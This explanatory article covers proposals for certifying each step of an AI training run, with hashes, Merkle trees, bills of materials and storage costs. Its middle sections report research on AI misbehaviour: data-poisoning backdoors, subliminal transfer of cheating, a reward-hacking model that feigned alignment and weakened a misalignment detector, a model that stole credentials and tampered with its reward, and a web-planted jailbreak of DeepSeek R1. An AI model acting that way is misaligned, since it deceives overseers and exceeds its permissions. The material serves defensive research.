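# Certifying Each Step of an AI Training Run

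## Why a finished model cannot show how it was trained

Large AI models, such as the language models behind chatbots and coding assistants, are neural networks, which compute their results using billions of stored numbers called weights. To train a model, a developer starts with random weights and runs a program that adjusts them over weeks or months using a large body of data. The result is a file of weights, which the developer may publish or keep behind a paid service. The file doesn't contain a list of the training texts or a log of the adjustments, so a customer, regulator or safety evaluator who wants to know how the model was trained has to rely on the developer's account.

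Per-step certification is a proposed remedy. The trainer (the party that runs the training and makes claims about it) would record every adjustment of the weights as it happens, and a certifier, which could be a person, an institution or a hardware device, would vouch for the record. Anyone who later checks the evidence is a verifier. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, and Mithril Security, a startup that builds secure computing environments for AI, published the proposal in July 2024. It draws on machine learning and cryptography.

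### Steps, optimisers and checkpoints

Training proceeds in steps. The program takes a batch, which is a small portion of the training data, and runs the current weights on it. A language model's usual task is to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. From the errors the program computes a gradient, which gives for every weight the direction and rate at which a change would raise the error, and it then moves each weight slightly the other way. One such update, from one batch, is a training step. Berghoff (2020), in *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks*, wrote it as a function:

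T(weights before, batch) = weights after

Training applies the function T repeatedly, turning the starting weights f₀ into f₁, then f₂, and eventually the finished model. In theory, anyone who knows f₀, T and the order of the batches can compute the finished model exactly.

The rule that turns gradients into changes is the optimiser, and most optimisers have a memory. AdamW, a common one, keeps two running averages for every weight. If g is the newest gradient, typical settings update them as follows:

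m ← 0.9m + 0.1g  
v ← 0.95v + 0.05g²

The weight then moves in proportion to m divided by the square root of v, apart from small corrections and a slight pull towards zero. Two runs with the same weights and the same next batch can therefore take different steps if their averages, m and v, differ. In practice T takes the weights and this optimiser state as input and returns new versions of both. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights and anything else needed to resume training from that point, most importantly the optimiser state.

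*K2-Horizon* (2026) shows the scale of a recent training effort. The K2 Team, at the Institute of Foundation Models of Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documented six models and was unusually open, releasing their data, code, logs and many checkpoints. The largest model has about 375 billion weights, and its final file is 758 gigabytes. Its pre-training, the long first stage that gives a model most of its knowledge, took 450,000 steps of about 33.5 million tokens each, or 15.1 trillion tokens in all. A further 57,000 steps of "mid-training" used more carefully chosen data and longer documents.

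Post-training came next. The team used reinforcement learning to make five specialist versions of the model. In this method, the model attempts tasks, a program scores the outcomes, and updates make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Much of the data in this stage does not exist until the model produces it. The team then merged the five specialists by combining their weights, which takes a few minutes and is not a training step. Finally, they fine-tuned the merged model, training it further on a narrower set of examples.

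The training run had many breaks. The team saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps. When the error jumped during pre-training, the team usually resumed from the latest checkpoint, but 40 times it went back further, once by 4,217 steps, and discarded the work in between. Halfway through pre-training, it kept the weights but discarded the optimiser state. Mid-training began from the average of four checkpoints. Outsiders know this because the team published it, and most developers publish far less.

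### Hashes, signatures and Merkle trees

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and if the function is well designed, nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash or to recover an unknown file from its hash. A verifier who holds 758 gigabytes of weights can hash them and compare the result with a published 64-character hash to learn whether the weights are identical to the file that produced the published hash.

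A digital signature ties a message to the holder of a secret key. The signer computes the signature with the secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. According to the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), in which the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries cooperate, a signature assures the reader that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody changed it afterwards. The signature does not show that the information was true when it was signed.

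Hashes also allow commitments. A trainer can publish the hash of a dataset in January and show the dataset itself to an auditor in June. If the hash matches, the auditor knows that this is the January dataset, while the public has learned nothing of its contents. (Where outsiders might guess the data, the trainer mixes in a secret random number before hashing, so that they cannot confirm a guess by hashing it.)

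If a whole dataset has only one hash, checking a single batch against it requires the entire dataset. A Merkle tree, or hash tree, avoids this by hashing the hashes in pairs until only one, the root, remains. In a toy example with two-digit hashes, suppose four batches A, B, C and D have the hashes 17, 42, 65 and 08. We combine two hashes by writing them side by side and taking the remainder after dividing by 97.

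| Node | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A and B together | remainder of 1742 | 93 |
| C and D together | remainder of 6508 | 09 |
| Root | remainder of 9309 | 94 |

The trainer publishes only the root, 94. Later a verifier asks to see batch C. The trainer hands over C and two hashes, 08 (for D) and 93 (for A and B together). The verifier hashes C to get 65, combines 65 with 08 to get 09, and combines 93 with 09 to get 94. This matches the published root, so the verifier accepts. If the trainer had substituted another batch with the hash 66, the same steps would have given 12 and then 00, and the verifier would have rejected it. Batches A, B and D stay private.

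The rule with 97 is insecure because anyone can find other numbers with the same remainder. Using a real hash function fixes this without changing the procedure. Each doubling of the collection adds only one hash to the check, so checking a tree over 450,000 steps takes 19 hashes. Berghoff, of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, has the trainer sign the root so that nobody can replace the tree unnoticed.

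### A bill of materials for a model

Software companies already keep a related document called a software bill of materials, a structured list of a program's components with their licences and dependencies. It helps users find out, for instance, whether a product contains a library with a known flaw. An AI bill of materials extends the list to datasets, base models, training code and settings. Unlike the more familiar model card, in which a developer describes what a model is for and how it performs, it organises supply-chain information for machines to read.

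In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published a voluntary list of the minimum contents of an AI bill of materials. It includes a hash of the model file, a hash of each dataset, the origin of the data, a description of the training techniques and the signature of the bill's author. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) argues that these bills should bind datasets cryptographically, as hashes do, rather than expose them, since many are too sensitive to publish.

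In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used an automatic generator to produce AI bills of materials for 97,940 models from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. Every bill had the required basic structure, but the fields specific to AI, such as limitations and meaningful descriptions, often had little or no content because the developers had never supplied the information.

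Even a bill with correct hashes of a dataset and a model does not prove that the trainer used that dataset for that model. The signature identifies who made the claim, and nothing on the G7 list proves that one file produced the other. For ordinary software, an outsider can sometimes check this by recompiling the source code and comparing the result. Some newer tools try to prove the connection for models. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a platform that creates a verifiable bill for every training job it runs.

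### The proposal of 2024 and its four premises

Aguirre and Millet (2024), in *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, start from this gap. Their case for the Future of Life Institute and Mithril Security comes down to four premises:

1. Neither inspecting nor testing a model's weights reveals where they came from.
2. Nobody can check a bill of materials by retraining the model, because retraining costs too much and does not reliably give the same weights.
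3. Each step of training must therefore be "recorded and certified by a trusted system or third party".
4. Modern hardware can do this by cryptographic means, without a trusted third party.

Aguirre and Millet do not specify the size of a "step". They ask for a record of the code, procedure, data and resulting weights "for each adaptation of the model", which on a strict reading means every update. Their prototype, AICert, covers the inputs and output of a fine-tuning job as a whole, rather than each update.

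**Origin from the weights.** Evidence on the first premise comes from disputes over where real models came from and from research on model "fingerprints". The Korean company Upstage had entered its model Solar Open 100B in a government contest for home-grown models. At the start of 2026, the head of a rival startup alleged that it derived from a Chinese model, GLM-4.5-Air, partly because the two had similar values in one small group of weights. According to Digital Today, Upstage's chief executive replied that this group made up about 0.0004 percent of the model and tends to look alike in unrelated models. He also showed training logs and checkpoints to some 70 people from industry and government. The Star's *Korea kicks off AI Squid Game* (2026) reports that the accuser apologised. Training records thus helped to answer a suspicion based partly on the weights, though Upstage itself supplied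 those records.

Other cases involved different clues. In March 2026 the coding tool Cursor released a model without mentioning that it had built it on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Cursor confirmed this after users noticed references to Kimi, while The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) credits the discovery to Kimi employees who examined the model. In July, US officials accused Moonshot of training its Kimi K3 on the outputs of American models, a practice called distillation. In *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, Shen (2026) reports that experts objected that the officials had offered no justification, and that a Moonshot employee argued that K3 and the American model in question were released only two weeks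 apart. Distillation is harder to trace than copying because the new model need not contain any of the old one's weights.

Fingerprinting gives more systematic results. *TokenPrint* (2026) put 250 factual questions to each of 32 models and compared the tokens that each model ranked highest. Models with documented family ties had more similar rankings, but according to the paper, outputs cannot reliably establish a model's exact origin. *Stemma* (2026) tests whether a suspect model is related to a given source model. The test requires the source's internal scores for possible next tokens and assumes that nobody has altered the suspect to evade it. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) relies on language models remembering recent training examples better than early ones. If a suspect's behaviour correlates with the order of examples in a known run, the suspect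 probably descends from that run.

These methods recover some information about a model's origin, so the first premise is too strong if it means that weights reveal nothing. But they all need a candidate ancestor to start from, and the palimpsest test also needs a record of the order of the training examples. A match can show that a known model contributed, but an auditor often wants to know that nothing else did, and none of these methods gives a full list of what went into a model. Ordinary testing has a similar limit. Berghoff argues that a network accepts so many possible inputs that tests are very unlikely to include the few that would expose data planted to manipulate it.

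The second premise makes two claims about retraining, one about its cost and one about its reproducibility. Testing the first requires the price of a second run, and testing the second requires a bit-by-bit comparison of repeated runs. The two main texts disagree on reproducibility. Aguirre and Millet say that identical code and data can yield different weights, while Berghoff treats the result as fully determined once the record holds everything the computation depends on, including random seeds. The question is whether a trainer can account for every such influence on real hardware. Cost matters less if the verifier repeats only part of a run, and Berghoff proposed re-running a few stretches between checkpoints.

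That scheme also bears on the third premise, the need for a certifier, because it has a record but no certifier. The trainer signs the root of a hash tree, and the verifier picks which stretches of training to repeat. If such spot checks work, a record is still necessary, but a trusted party that watches every step may not be. The relevant evidence is an analysis of what a dishonest trainer could do undetected when the record is coarse or only partly checked. Experience with outside auditors is also relevant, since a third party can certify only what the trainer lets it see.

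Aguirre and Millet use the Trusted Platform Module, a security chip found in most servers, in place of a third party. The chip can produce an attestation, a signed statement about which software a machine is running, and their prototype uses this to bind the inputs of training to the resulting weights. The fourth premise therefore depends on which parts of a training cluster the chip measures, how well such devices have withstood attack, and who controls their keys. It also depends on what counts as a third party, because a verifier who accepts the chip's signature trusts the company that made the chip.

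## What integrity means and what a certificate would establish

A certificate is useful only if its reader knows what it covers, whether a chip or an auditor signs it. The usual word for what it covers is "integrity", which in computer security means that data and systems remain authentic and uncorrupted. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on sabotage and hidden loyalties in AI, applies the word to systems free from "secret or unauthorized modifications" that could compromise their behaviour.

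This definition combines several properties. Banerjee and Aarne count it as an attack on integrity if someone swaps the finished weights for another file, and also if someone plants text on public websites and an honest trainer collects it. Planted text can corrupt a model even though nobody has touched the trainer's systems. It helps to separate four properties:

| Property | Meaning | Example of a failure |
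|---|---|---|
| Procedural integrity | The weights came from the declared data, code and settings and from nothing else | Someone alters the weights between two recorded steps |
| Soundness of the training data | The declared data contain nothing that gives the model harmful or hidden behaviour | The declared web pages include planted documents |
| Completeness | The trainer did no relevant training outside the record | The trainer fine-tunes a copy after the record ends |
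| Good behaviour | The finished model acts as its developer and users can reasonably expect | The model cheats on the tasks people give it |

Procedural integrity concerns one chain of steps, from declared starting weights to a particular final file. It is easily confused with completeness, which concerns anything outside that chain, such as earlier training that produced the starting weights or a separate model that the trainer built to generate data.

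Software security makes a similar distinction. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry standard for protecting software from tampering between source code and user. It defines build integrity as the assurance that a package comes from the correct, unmodified sources by the producer's own recipe. The standard does not cover code quality or producers who intentionally write malicious software. In the SolarWinds attack, intruders entered the company's build system and inserted malicious code during each build. SLSA makes this kind of breach harder. SpySheriff, by contrast, was a malicious program that its producer sold as protection against spyware. A perfect build record would have confirmed only that the program was built as its producer intended.

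### What follows from a valid certificate

Let sᵢ be the weights and optimiser state after step i, and dᵢ the next batch. If T is the declared training step, a certificate covering all n steps establishes that

T(sᵢ, dᵢ) = sᵢ₊₁ for every i from 0 to n − 1,

and that sₙ contains the weights the customer received. This is procedural integrity. The equation holds for a poisoned batch just as it does for a clean one, so it gives no evidence that the data are sound. It begins at s₀ and follows a single chain, so it leaves completeness open. And although it fixes every number in the final model, it does not tell anyone how a model with those numbers will behave.

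Liu and Sharma describe a certificate of this kind in *Training Witnesses* (2026). It is meant to give a verifier confidence that a model came from a stream of inputs "with no undeclared updates". They assume that the trainer is malicious and controls the training script, the data pipeline, the memory and the storage, while the verifier has a copy of the starting state. A verifier can also use the certificate to check whether the trainer used a particular piece of data. This could expose a trainer who trained a model on a test's questions and then reported its score on that test, but only if the verifier knows which data to ask about.

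A certificate can rule out a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to some trigger) that someone added through an undeclared step, but it remains valid if the backdoor comes from the declared data. Berghoff writes that the method guarantees that the trainer used the data it provided, but that someone must still check those data for manipulation. Aguirre and Millet write that a verifier could attest that fine-tuning introduced no backdoors. This claim is too broad, and later in the same article they acknowledge that their project does not yet address poisoned datasets or models.

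### Who might break integrity

Outside attackers range from terrorist groups to states, and Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely to attempt an attack. If an outsider breaks in and replaces a checkpoint, a certificate would expose the gap in the chain of steps. But outsiders can also influence a model without breaking in, because much training data comes from the public web. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used to train its R1 model. Users could then bypass the model's safeguards. A certificate might not expose this kind of attack, because every training step can be exactly what the trainer declares.

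Insiders already have access. In 2024 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, sued a former intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. According to The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024), the company alleged a deliberate attack on its infrastructure for training language models. TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024) reports that the alleged tampering took place in June and July 2024, after a dispute over resources, and that ByteDance said the tampering did not affect official projects.

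The trainer may also be the culprit. Aguirre and Millet worry that developers may train a model to pass safety tests but behave differently in use, and that competitive pressure may lead them to under-report how much training or improvisation went into a model. Banerjee and Aarne add executives, who can often override security controls and could give a model a secret loyalty to themselves. The word "unauthorized" helps little here, since an executive can authorize almost anything. The evidence needed also depends on who is suspected. A company guarding against its own staff can rely on logs and keys it controls, but an outsider who suspects the company needs evidence the company could not have forged.

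Finally, an AI agent working in the trainer's systems could interfere. AI companies already use models to write code, which could give a misaligned model (one with goals its developers did not intend) a chance to tamper with its successor's training. Banerjee and Aarne judged that current models probably lacked the ability to do this. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) has since described an experimental model at the AI company Anthropic that stole credentials and attacked computer infrastructure in simulations. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward, the score that guides its training. It did these things to score well on its tasks, and the researchers found no sign that it sabotaged research or tried to preserve itself. If an agent like this changed the training code before the trainer declared it, the certificate would cover the altered code.

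### Poisoned documents in the declared data

A trainer can truthfully declare every document it used even if an attacker wrote some of them. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, measured how few such documents are enough to compromise a model. They trained 72 language models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per weight, and also trained the two smallest on half and double that amount. Into the training data they mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents intended to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, and they ran every combination with three random seeds.

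The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and for the largest model the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training tokens. In these experiments, the absolute number of poisoned documents mattered. Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern in fine-tuning, even when they raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison.

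Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and more complex ones may need more documents. The team did not test whether the backdoors survive the safety training that normally follows pre-training. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean data slowly weakened the effect.

Even so, the data would be hard to check. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, and a single pre-training step of K2-Horizon used about 80 times as many. Nobody has shown that 250 documents would corrupt a model of K2-Horizon's size. If they did, every step that contained one would still give the recorded result when a verifier repeated it. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that if the finding held for a model trained on 100 trillion tokens, an attacker who poisoned 0.00029 percent of the data could get past even a filter that catches 99.9 percent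 of poisoned text.

### Harmless-looking data from another model

A careful reader might recognise a planted document, but reading the data does not help against subliminal learning, an effect Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. They gave one model, the teacher, a trait such as a preference for owls and had it produce unrelated material, such as lists of numbers. They removed anything that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the rest. The student often picked up the trait anyway.

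van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment and confirmed the effect. They also extended it from animals to politicians. A student of the model Qwen2.5-7B that had learned from an ordinary teacher's numbers named Donald Trump as its favourite in about 0.06 percent of answers. When the teacher's instructions were to love him, the figure was about 78 percent. The numbers themselves gave almost nothing away. A statistical classifier that tried to tell a panda-loving teacher's lists from ordinary ones scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But the effect was uneven. Some animals became less popular with the student, and a third model, Ministral 8B, hardly changed.

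More consequential traits can pass between models too. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) used a chess task that a model can win only by cheating. Students trained on number sequences from a cheating teacher tried to cheat in 58.3 percent of games, compared with 10.9 percent for the original model. In another test, a student partly acquired a backdoor. It responded in French to 23.5 percent of prompts with a female name and to none with a male name, though its training data contained neither names nor French.

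Researchers disagree about how much subliminal learning matters for ordinary training. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute the effect to LoRA, a less expensive form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and often when the model's standing instructions changed between training and testing. *Beyond Owls* used LoRA for all its students, so its results don't show whether the effect occurs without it. Banerjee and Aarne write that teacher and student must descend from the same base model, but that limit now looks weaker because *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found transfer between small models with different starting weights and even different sizes.

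A certificate could confirm that a dataset matches its hash and passes a content check, but the dataset could still be unsound because of the model that generated it. Banerjee and Aarne therefore recommend recording which model generated each piece of synthetic data. They knew of no way to detect subliminal learning in a dataset. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) has since reported a method that identified and prevented the transfer in experiments with a 7-billion-weight model, without harming its performance on the task.

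### A faithful run with a reward that could be gamed

A model can turn out badly even when nobody has tampered with anything. In reinforcement learning, a model may find a way to score well without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. In November 2025 Anthropic reported on a model that learned to do this in real programming environments after researchers gave it hints. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the model also began to consider harmful goals and to pretend it shared its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to help with code for their safety study, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment. Standard corrective training made the model behave well in conversation, but it remained misaligned in programming work.

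*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reproduced the main result with Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, and 103 coding problems whose tests were deliberately wrong. Misalignment rose when the model began to cheat, and did not rise in runs where it never learned to cheat. When the instructions described cheating as acceptable in this setting, models still cheated, but their misalignment scores stayed close to those of models that never learned to. A training record that left out those few words of instruction would therefore lack an important cause of the difference.

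Jose and Stastny also tried to prevent the problem. They trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model then spoke more favourably of reward hacking, as intended. But after reinforcement learning, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models that had not seen the documents. An auditor who inspected this dataset would have found documents meant to make the model safer.

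Testing the finished model may not show whether it is aligned either. Qi and colleagues trained an experimental model in 80 production environments that they knew were open to reward hacking. It misbehaved severely where it could see a grader or a score to win, but appeared aligned in tests that had neither. After cybersecurity incidents involving its released models, Anthropic acknowledged that its audits before release had not revealed misalignment that severe. A trainer could obtain a valid certificate for every step of a run like the one Qi and colleagues used.

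### What a record is worth after a fault

A reliable record still narrows the search for why a model misbehaved. Without one, an investigator has to consider altered weights, undeclared data and secret code changes, as well as faults in what the trainer declared. A valid certificate rules out tampering within the recorded run, so the investigator can concentrate on the declared data, code and settings, and on training outside the record.

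The record also helps investigators. A Merkle tree can show that a suspect document was in the dataset, and a log of batches can show at which step the model was trained on it. Checkpoints let investigators compare the model at different stages of training. Qi and colleagues found that their starting checkpoint never carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, which points to the later reinforcement learning as the cause. They had designed the experiment and knew where to look, but authenticated checkpoints would allow the same comparison in a real investigation. If a trainer has recorded the source of its synthetic data, it can also withdraw everything that a compromised model wrote.

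Banerjee and Aarne argue along these lines for logging every change to the training data, and SLSA asks software producers to keep their change history for investigations. For AI, the value of such records to investigators has not been demonstrated. To trace a fault to its source, investigators need methods that connect a model's behaviour to particular training examples, and Banerjee and Aarne consider these methods underdeveloped. Subliminal learning is especially hard to trace because there may be no single example to find.

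A record also makes lying harder. A trainer who commits to a dataset during training cannot replace it with a cleaner one after an accusation. If Upstage had published commitments during its run, it could have ruled out any suspicion that it prepared its logs afterwards. A trainer who has used forbidden data must either list the data or forge the steps that used them, and the risk of being caught forging depends on how many steps the verifier checks. The trainer can still list harmful data and hope that nobody recognises them among trillions of tokens. But if the trainer has to keep the data, an investigator can examine them later if the model's behaviour gives a reason to.

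## What the record of a training step must contain

An investigator or certifier can use a training record only if it holds everything they need to repeat a step. The short formula T(sᵢ, dᵢ) = sᵢ₊₁ leaves several inputs unstated. In full, a step is

(wᵢ₊₁, oᵢ₊₁) = T(wᵢ, oᵢ, dᵢ, c, hᵢ, rᵢ)

where w stands for the weights, o for the optimiser state, d for the batch, c for the code, h for the settings and r for the random seed. Settings include the learning rate, which scales the size of each update. The seed is a number from which the program derives its random choices, such as the order of the data. Different chips can round the same calculation differently, which complicates the comparison of results but does not shorten the list of inputs.

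The record needs a commitment to each input, to the result, and to the connection between one step and the next.

| Item | What the record holds | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Old weights | Their hash | The trainer can start the step from another model |
| Optimiser state | Its hash | The trainer can choose a state that moves the weights where it likes |
| Batch | A hash of each example, and their order | The trainer can swap the data, or look for data that fit afterwards |
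| Code | A hash of the whole update program | The trainer can add an undeclared operation |
| Settings and seed | Their values | An honest step may not reproduce, and a dishonest trainer can blame the settings |
| New weights and optimiser state | Their hashes | The verifier has nothing to compare with the repeated step |
| Links | The hash of the previous entry | The trainer can join pieces of different runs |

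*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a cryptographic proof for fine-tuning and lists similar kinds of tampering that a proof should expose: swapped examples, skipped or reordered updates, and changed settings.

The optimiser state is easy to overlook because it is not part of the finished model. Suppose a weight has a gradient of 1 and v = 1 under the AdamW rule given earlier. If the running average m is also 1, it stays at 1 after the update, and the weight moves down by the learning rate. If the trainer declares m = −3 instead, the new average is 0.9 × (−3) + 0.1 = −2.6, and the weight moves up by 2.6 times the learning rate. A trainer who could declare any averages could therefore steer each weight separately.

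The record must contain a commitment to the data, even if the trainer plans to reveal the data only on request. Without one, a trainer could publish a plausible series of weights and later construct a dataset that appears to produce them. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021), an early scheme for proving that someone trained a model, requires a signature of the data for this reason.

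Liu and Sharma point out that an update program's code could contain an entire training set, in which case the declared batches would be a poor record of the training data. They therefore limit the program's size and record it in the compiled form that JAX and PyTorch, two widely used training libraries, can export. In that form, the program can read only its declared inputs.

### Linking the steps

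Every recorded step can be correct without the steps forming a single training run. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that *SciCheck*, their scheme for checking scientists' training runs, does not require the recorded segments to join up or to end at the submitted model, so a scientist could record one run honestly and submit the model from another. A verifier can prevent this by checking that the hash at the end of each segment matches the hash at the start of the next, and that the last hash matches the submitted model.

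*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a protocol for companies that pay a provider to fine-tune a model, avoids the problem by recording a single sequence of states, so the end of one interval is the same entry as the start of the next. The verifier also checks that the sequence begins with the agreed starting model and ends with the delivered one, and that the provider has not changed any weights it was supposed to leave alone.

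Liu and Sharma's system builds the entry for each step in a fixed order. It first records commitments to the weights, optimiser state and batch, then commitments to the new weights and optimiser state. It then decides at random whether to repeat the step and, if it does, records the outcome. If the trainer saves a checkpoint, the system also records the checkpoint's hash and a few randomly chosen weights. Each entry contains the hash of the previous one, so nobody can alter an old entry without breaking every later link. The system signs each entry with a new key and retires the old one, so someone who steals the current key cannot re-sign earlier entries.

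Such a chain protects the entries from later changes, but a trainer could still build a correctly linked chain from made-up hashes. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) proposes a ledger with the step number, the batch's document identifiers, test scores and a commitment to the new weights. The paper acknowledges that this ledger does not show that the trainer computed anything correctly. Someone still has to repeat some of the steps or obtain another kind of evidence that they took place.

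### Berghoff's signed tree

Berghoff's scheme of 2020 uses a signed hash tree instead of a chain. For a complete check, the tree contains:

- a description of how to read the other entries, including the total number of steps
- the network's set-up, such as the number and size of its layers
- the training method: the loss function (the formula that measures the model's errors), the optimiser, the settings and the random seeds
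- a numbered list with the hash of every training example
- the numbers of the examples in each batch, in order
- the starting weights

The trainer stores the training data outside the tree. The verifier first checks the signature, then recomputes the root from the tree's contents and checks the training data against their hashes. Finally, the verifier repeats the whole run and compares the result with the finished model.

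Since few verifiers can carry out that last task, Berghoff also describes a partial check, in which the tree includes intermediate checkpoints. For each checkpoint, the trainer records the step number, the weights, the optimiser state, and the indices of the examples used before the next checkpoint. The trainer also records the random number generator's state if it does not follow from the original seed and the step number. A verifier can then pick any stretch between two checkpoints, load the first, repeat the steps and see whether they produce the second. The trainer has to reveal only the data for that stretch.

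Berghoff arranges the checkpoints in a binary tree because the verifier opens only a few of them and needs short proofs. Within a checkpoint, the verifier needs all the weights at once, so a wider tree, such as one with 16 branches at each node, saves space.

One weakness of the scheme is that a trainer can declare an ordinary number of steps between two checkpoints but run many more, with a large amount of poisoned data. Only a verifier who repeats that stretch of training can be sure of catching this, and Berghoff calculates how likely random checks are to miss it. Recording a hash for every step would not remove the weakness, because the trainer could invent the hashes between the two checkpoints.

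Berghoff's list also names the training method but does not include the program itself. Two programs can implement the same optimiser but add numbers in different orders or store them at different precisions. Su and colleagues therefore fix the numerical precision, the preprocessing of the data and the rule for combining partial results before training starts. Berghoff expected others to extend the list and called for a standard version, so that trainers and verifiers could use each other's records.

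### Why the commitment comes before the choice

A partial check works only if the trainer must commit to the whole record before learning which parts the verifier will open. Suppose a run has 1,800 stretches between checkpoints and the verifier will repeat 20 of them. A trainer who knows which 20 can compute those honestly and invent the other 1,780. The honest stretches can begin from invented checkpoints, because the verifier takes the starting state from the record. If the trainer must publish the root first, they cannot change a stretch after the verifier chooses it.

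A signature alone does not guarantee this order, because a dishonest trainer could sign a second tree after hearing the verifier's choice. The trainer therefore needs to deposit the root somewhere the trainer cannot change it later. Jia and colleagues suggest a timestamp or a public ledger. In *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, also separates capturing and committing the evidence from evaluating it. Its design draws random samples from the records after they are committed.

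The random choice also needs a source that the trainer cannot predict or influence. If the choice depended only on the published root, a trainer could keep changing an unimportant detail of the record and recomputing the root until the draw missed every false stretch. Su and colleagues prevent this by combining the committed roots with a public random number published only after the roots are committed. This number could be the hash of a later entry in a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls.

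Timing becomes harder when checks take place during training. In Nguyen and colleagues' design, the trainer publishes one root after each epoch (a full pass through the data) and then learns which of that epoch's segments to keep for the verifier. The total number of checks is fixed, so once the trainer has learned of the last one, it knows that nobody will check the rest of the run. The team suggests choosing each segment independently with a fixed probability instead, so that the trainer cannot predict later checks from earlier ones.

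### Storing a million steps

When Berghoff wrote, large networks had up to about 134 million weights. Storing one checkpoint and its hashes took at most 1 gigabyte, or 2 with the optimiser state. The largest Llama 3 model, which Meta described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes. Meta planned its learning rates over 1.2 million steps, so a run of a million steps is a realistic example. Keeping the weights after every step would take

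810 gigabytes × 1,000,000 = 810 petabytes,

while keeping one 32-byte hash per step would take

32 bytes × 1,000,000 = 32 megabytes.

A verifier cannot resume training from a hash, so the trainer also has to keep some full states, including the optimiser's. AdamW stores two averages per parameter, at four bytes each, which add 3.24 terabytes to the 810 gigabytes of weights, for a total of about 4.05 terabytes per state. The usual compromise is to keep a full state every k steps and a hash for every step. The verifier then starts from the nearest earlier state and repeats the steps up to the one being checked.

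| Steps between saved states | States saved | Weights only | With optimiser state | Most steps to repeat to check one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 810 petabytes | 4,050 petabytes | 1 |
| 250 | 4,000 | 3.24 petabytes | 16.2 petabytes | 250 |
| 2,000 | 500 | 405 terabytes | 2.03 petabytes | 2,000 |

Su and colleagues measured this saving when they fine-tuned a Qwen3 model. Keeping evidence every 2,000 steps instead of every step reduced storage and transmission by a factor of 1,996. But the verifier had to repeat longer intervals. Small numerical differences can build up over these intervals, so the verifier may also have to accept larger differences from the trainer's result.

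Saving states costs time as well as space. According to *GoCkpt* (2025), conventional checkpointing halts or slows the chips while they copy weights and optimiser state to the host computers' memory. Liu and Sharma, whose system repeats randomly chosen steps during training, work out how often to copy the state. If copying takes time γ, repeating a step takes time ε, and the system checks each step with probability p, then copying every N steps costs on average

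γ/N + pε(N − 1)/2

per training step. Copying less often lowers the first term and raises the second, and the sum is smallest when N is about √(2γ/pε). If copying takes as long as a training step and the system checks 1 percent of steps, the best interval is about 14 steps.

The hashes take up only 32 megabytes, but the trainer must read the entire state to compute each one. Liu and Sharma use a fingerprint for the weights that takes less work to compute. They multiply each table of weights by a fixed random table with far fewer columns and hash the result. Unlike an ordinary hash, this fingerprint can stay the same when the weights change, but only if many weights change at once. Checking a randomly chosen weight is more likely to reveal such a change. While repeating 1 percent of the steps on a model with 2 billion weights, the whole system made training take at most 1.19 times as long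 and use at most 1.11 times as much memory. Its performance on a model 200 times larger is unknown.

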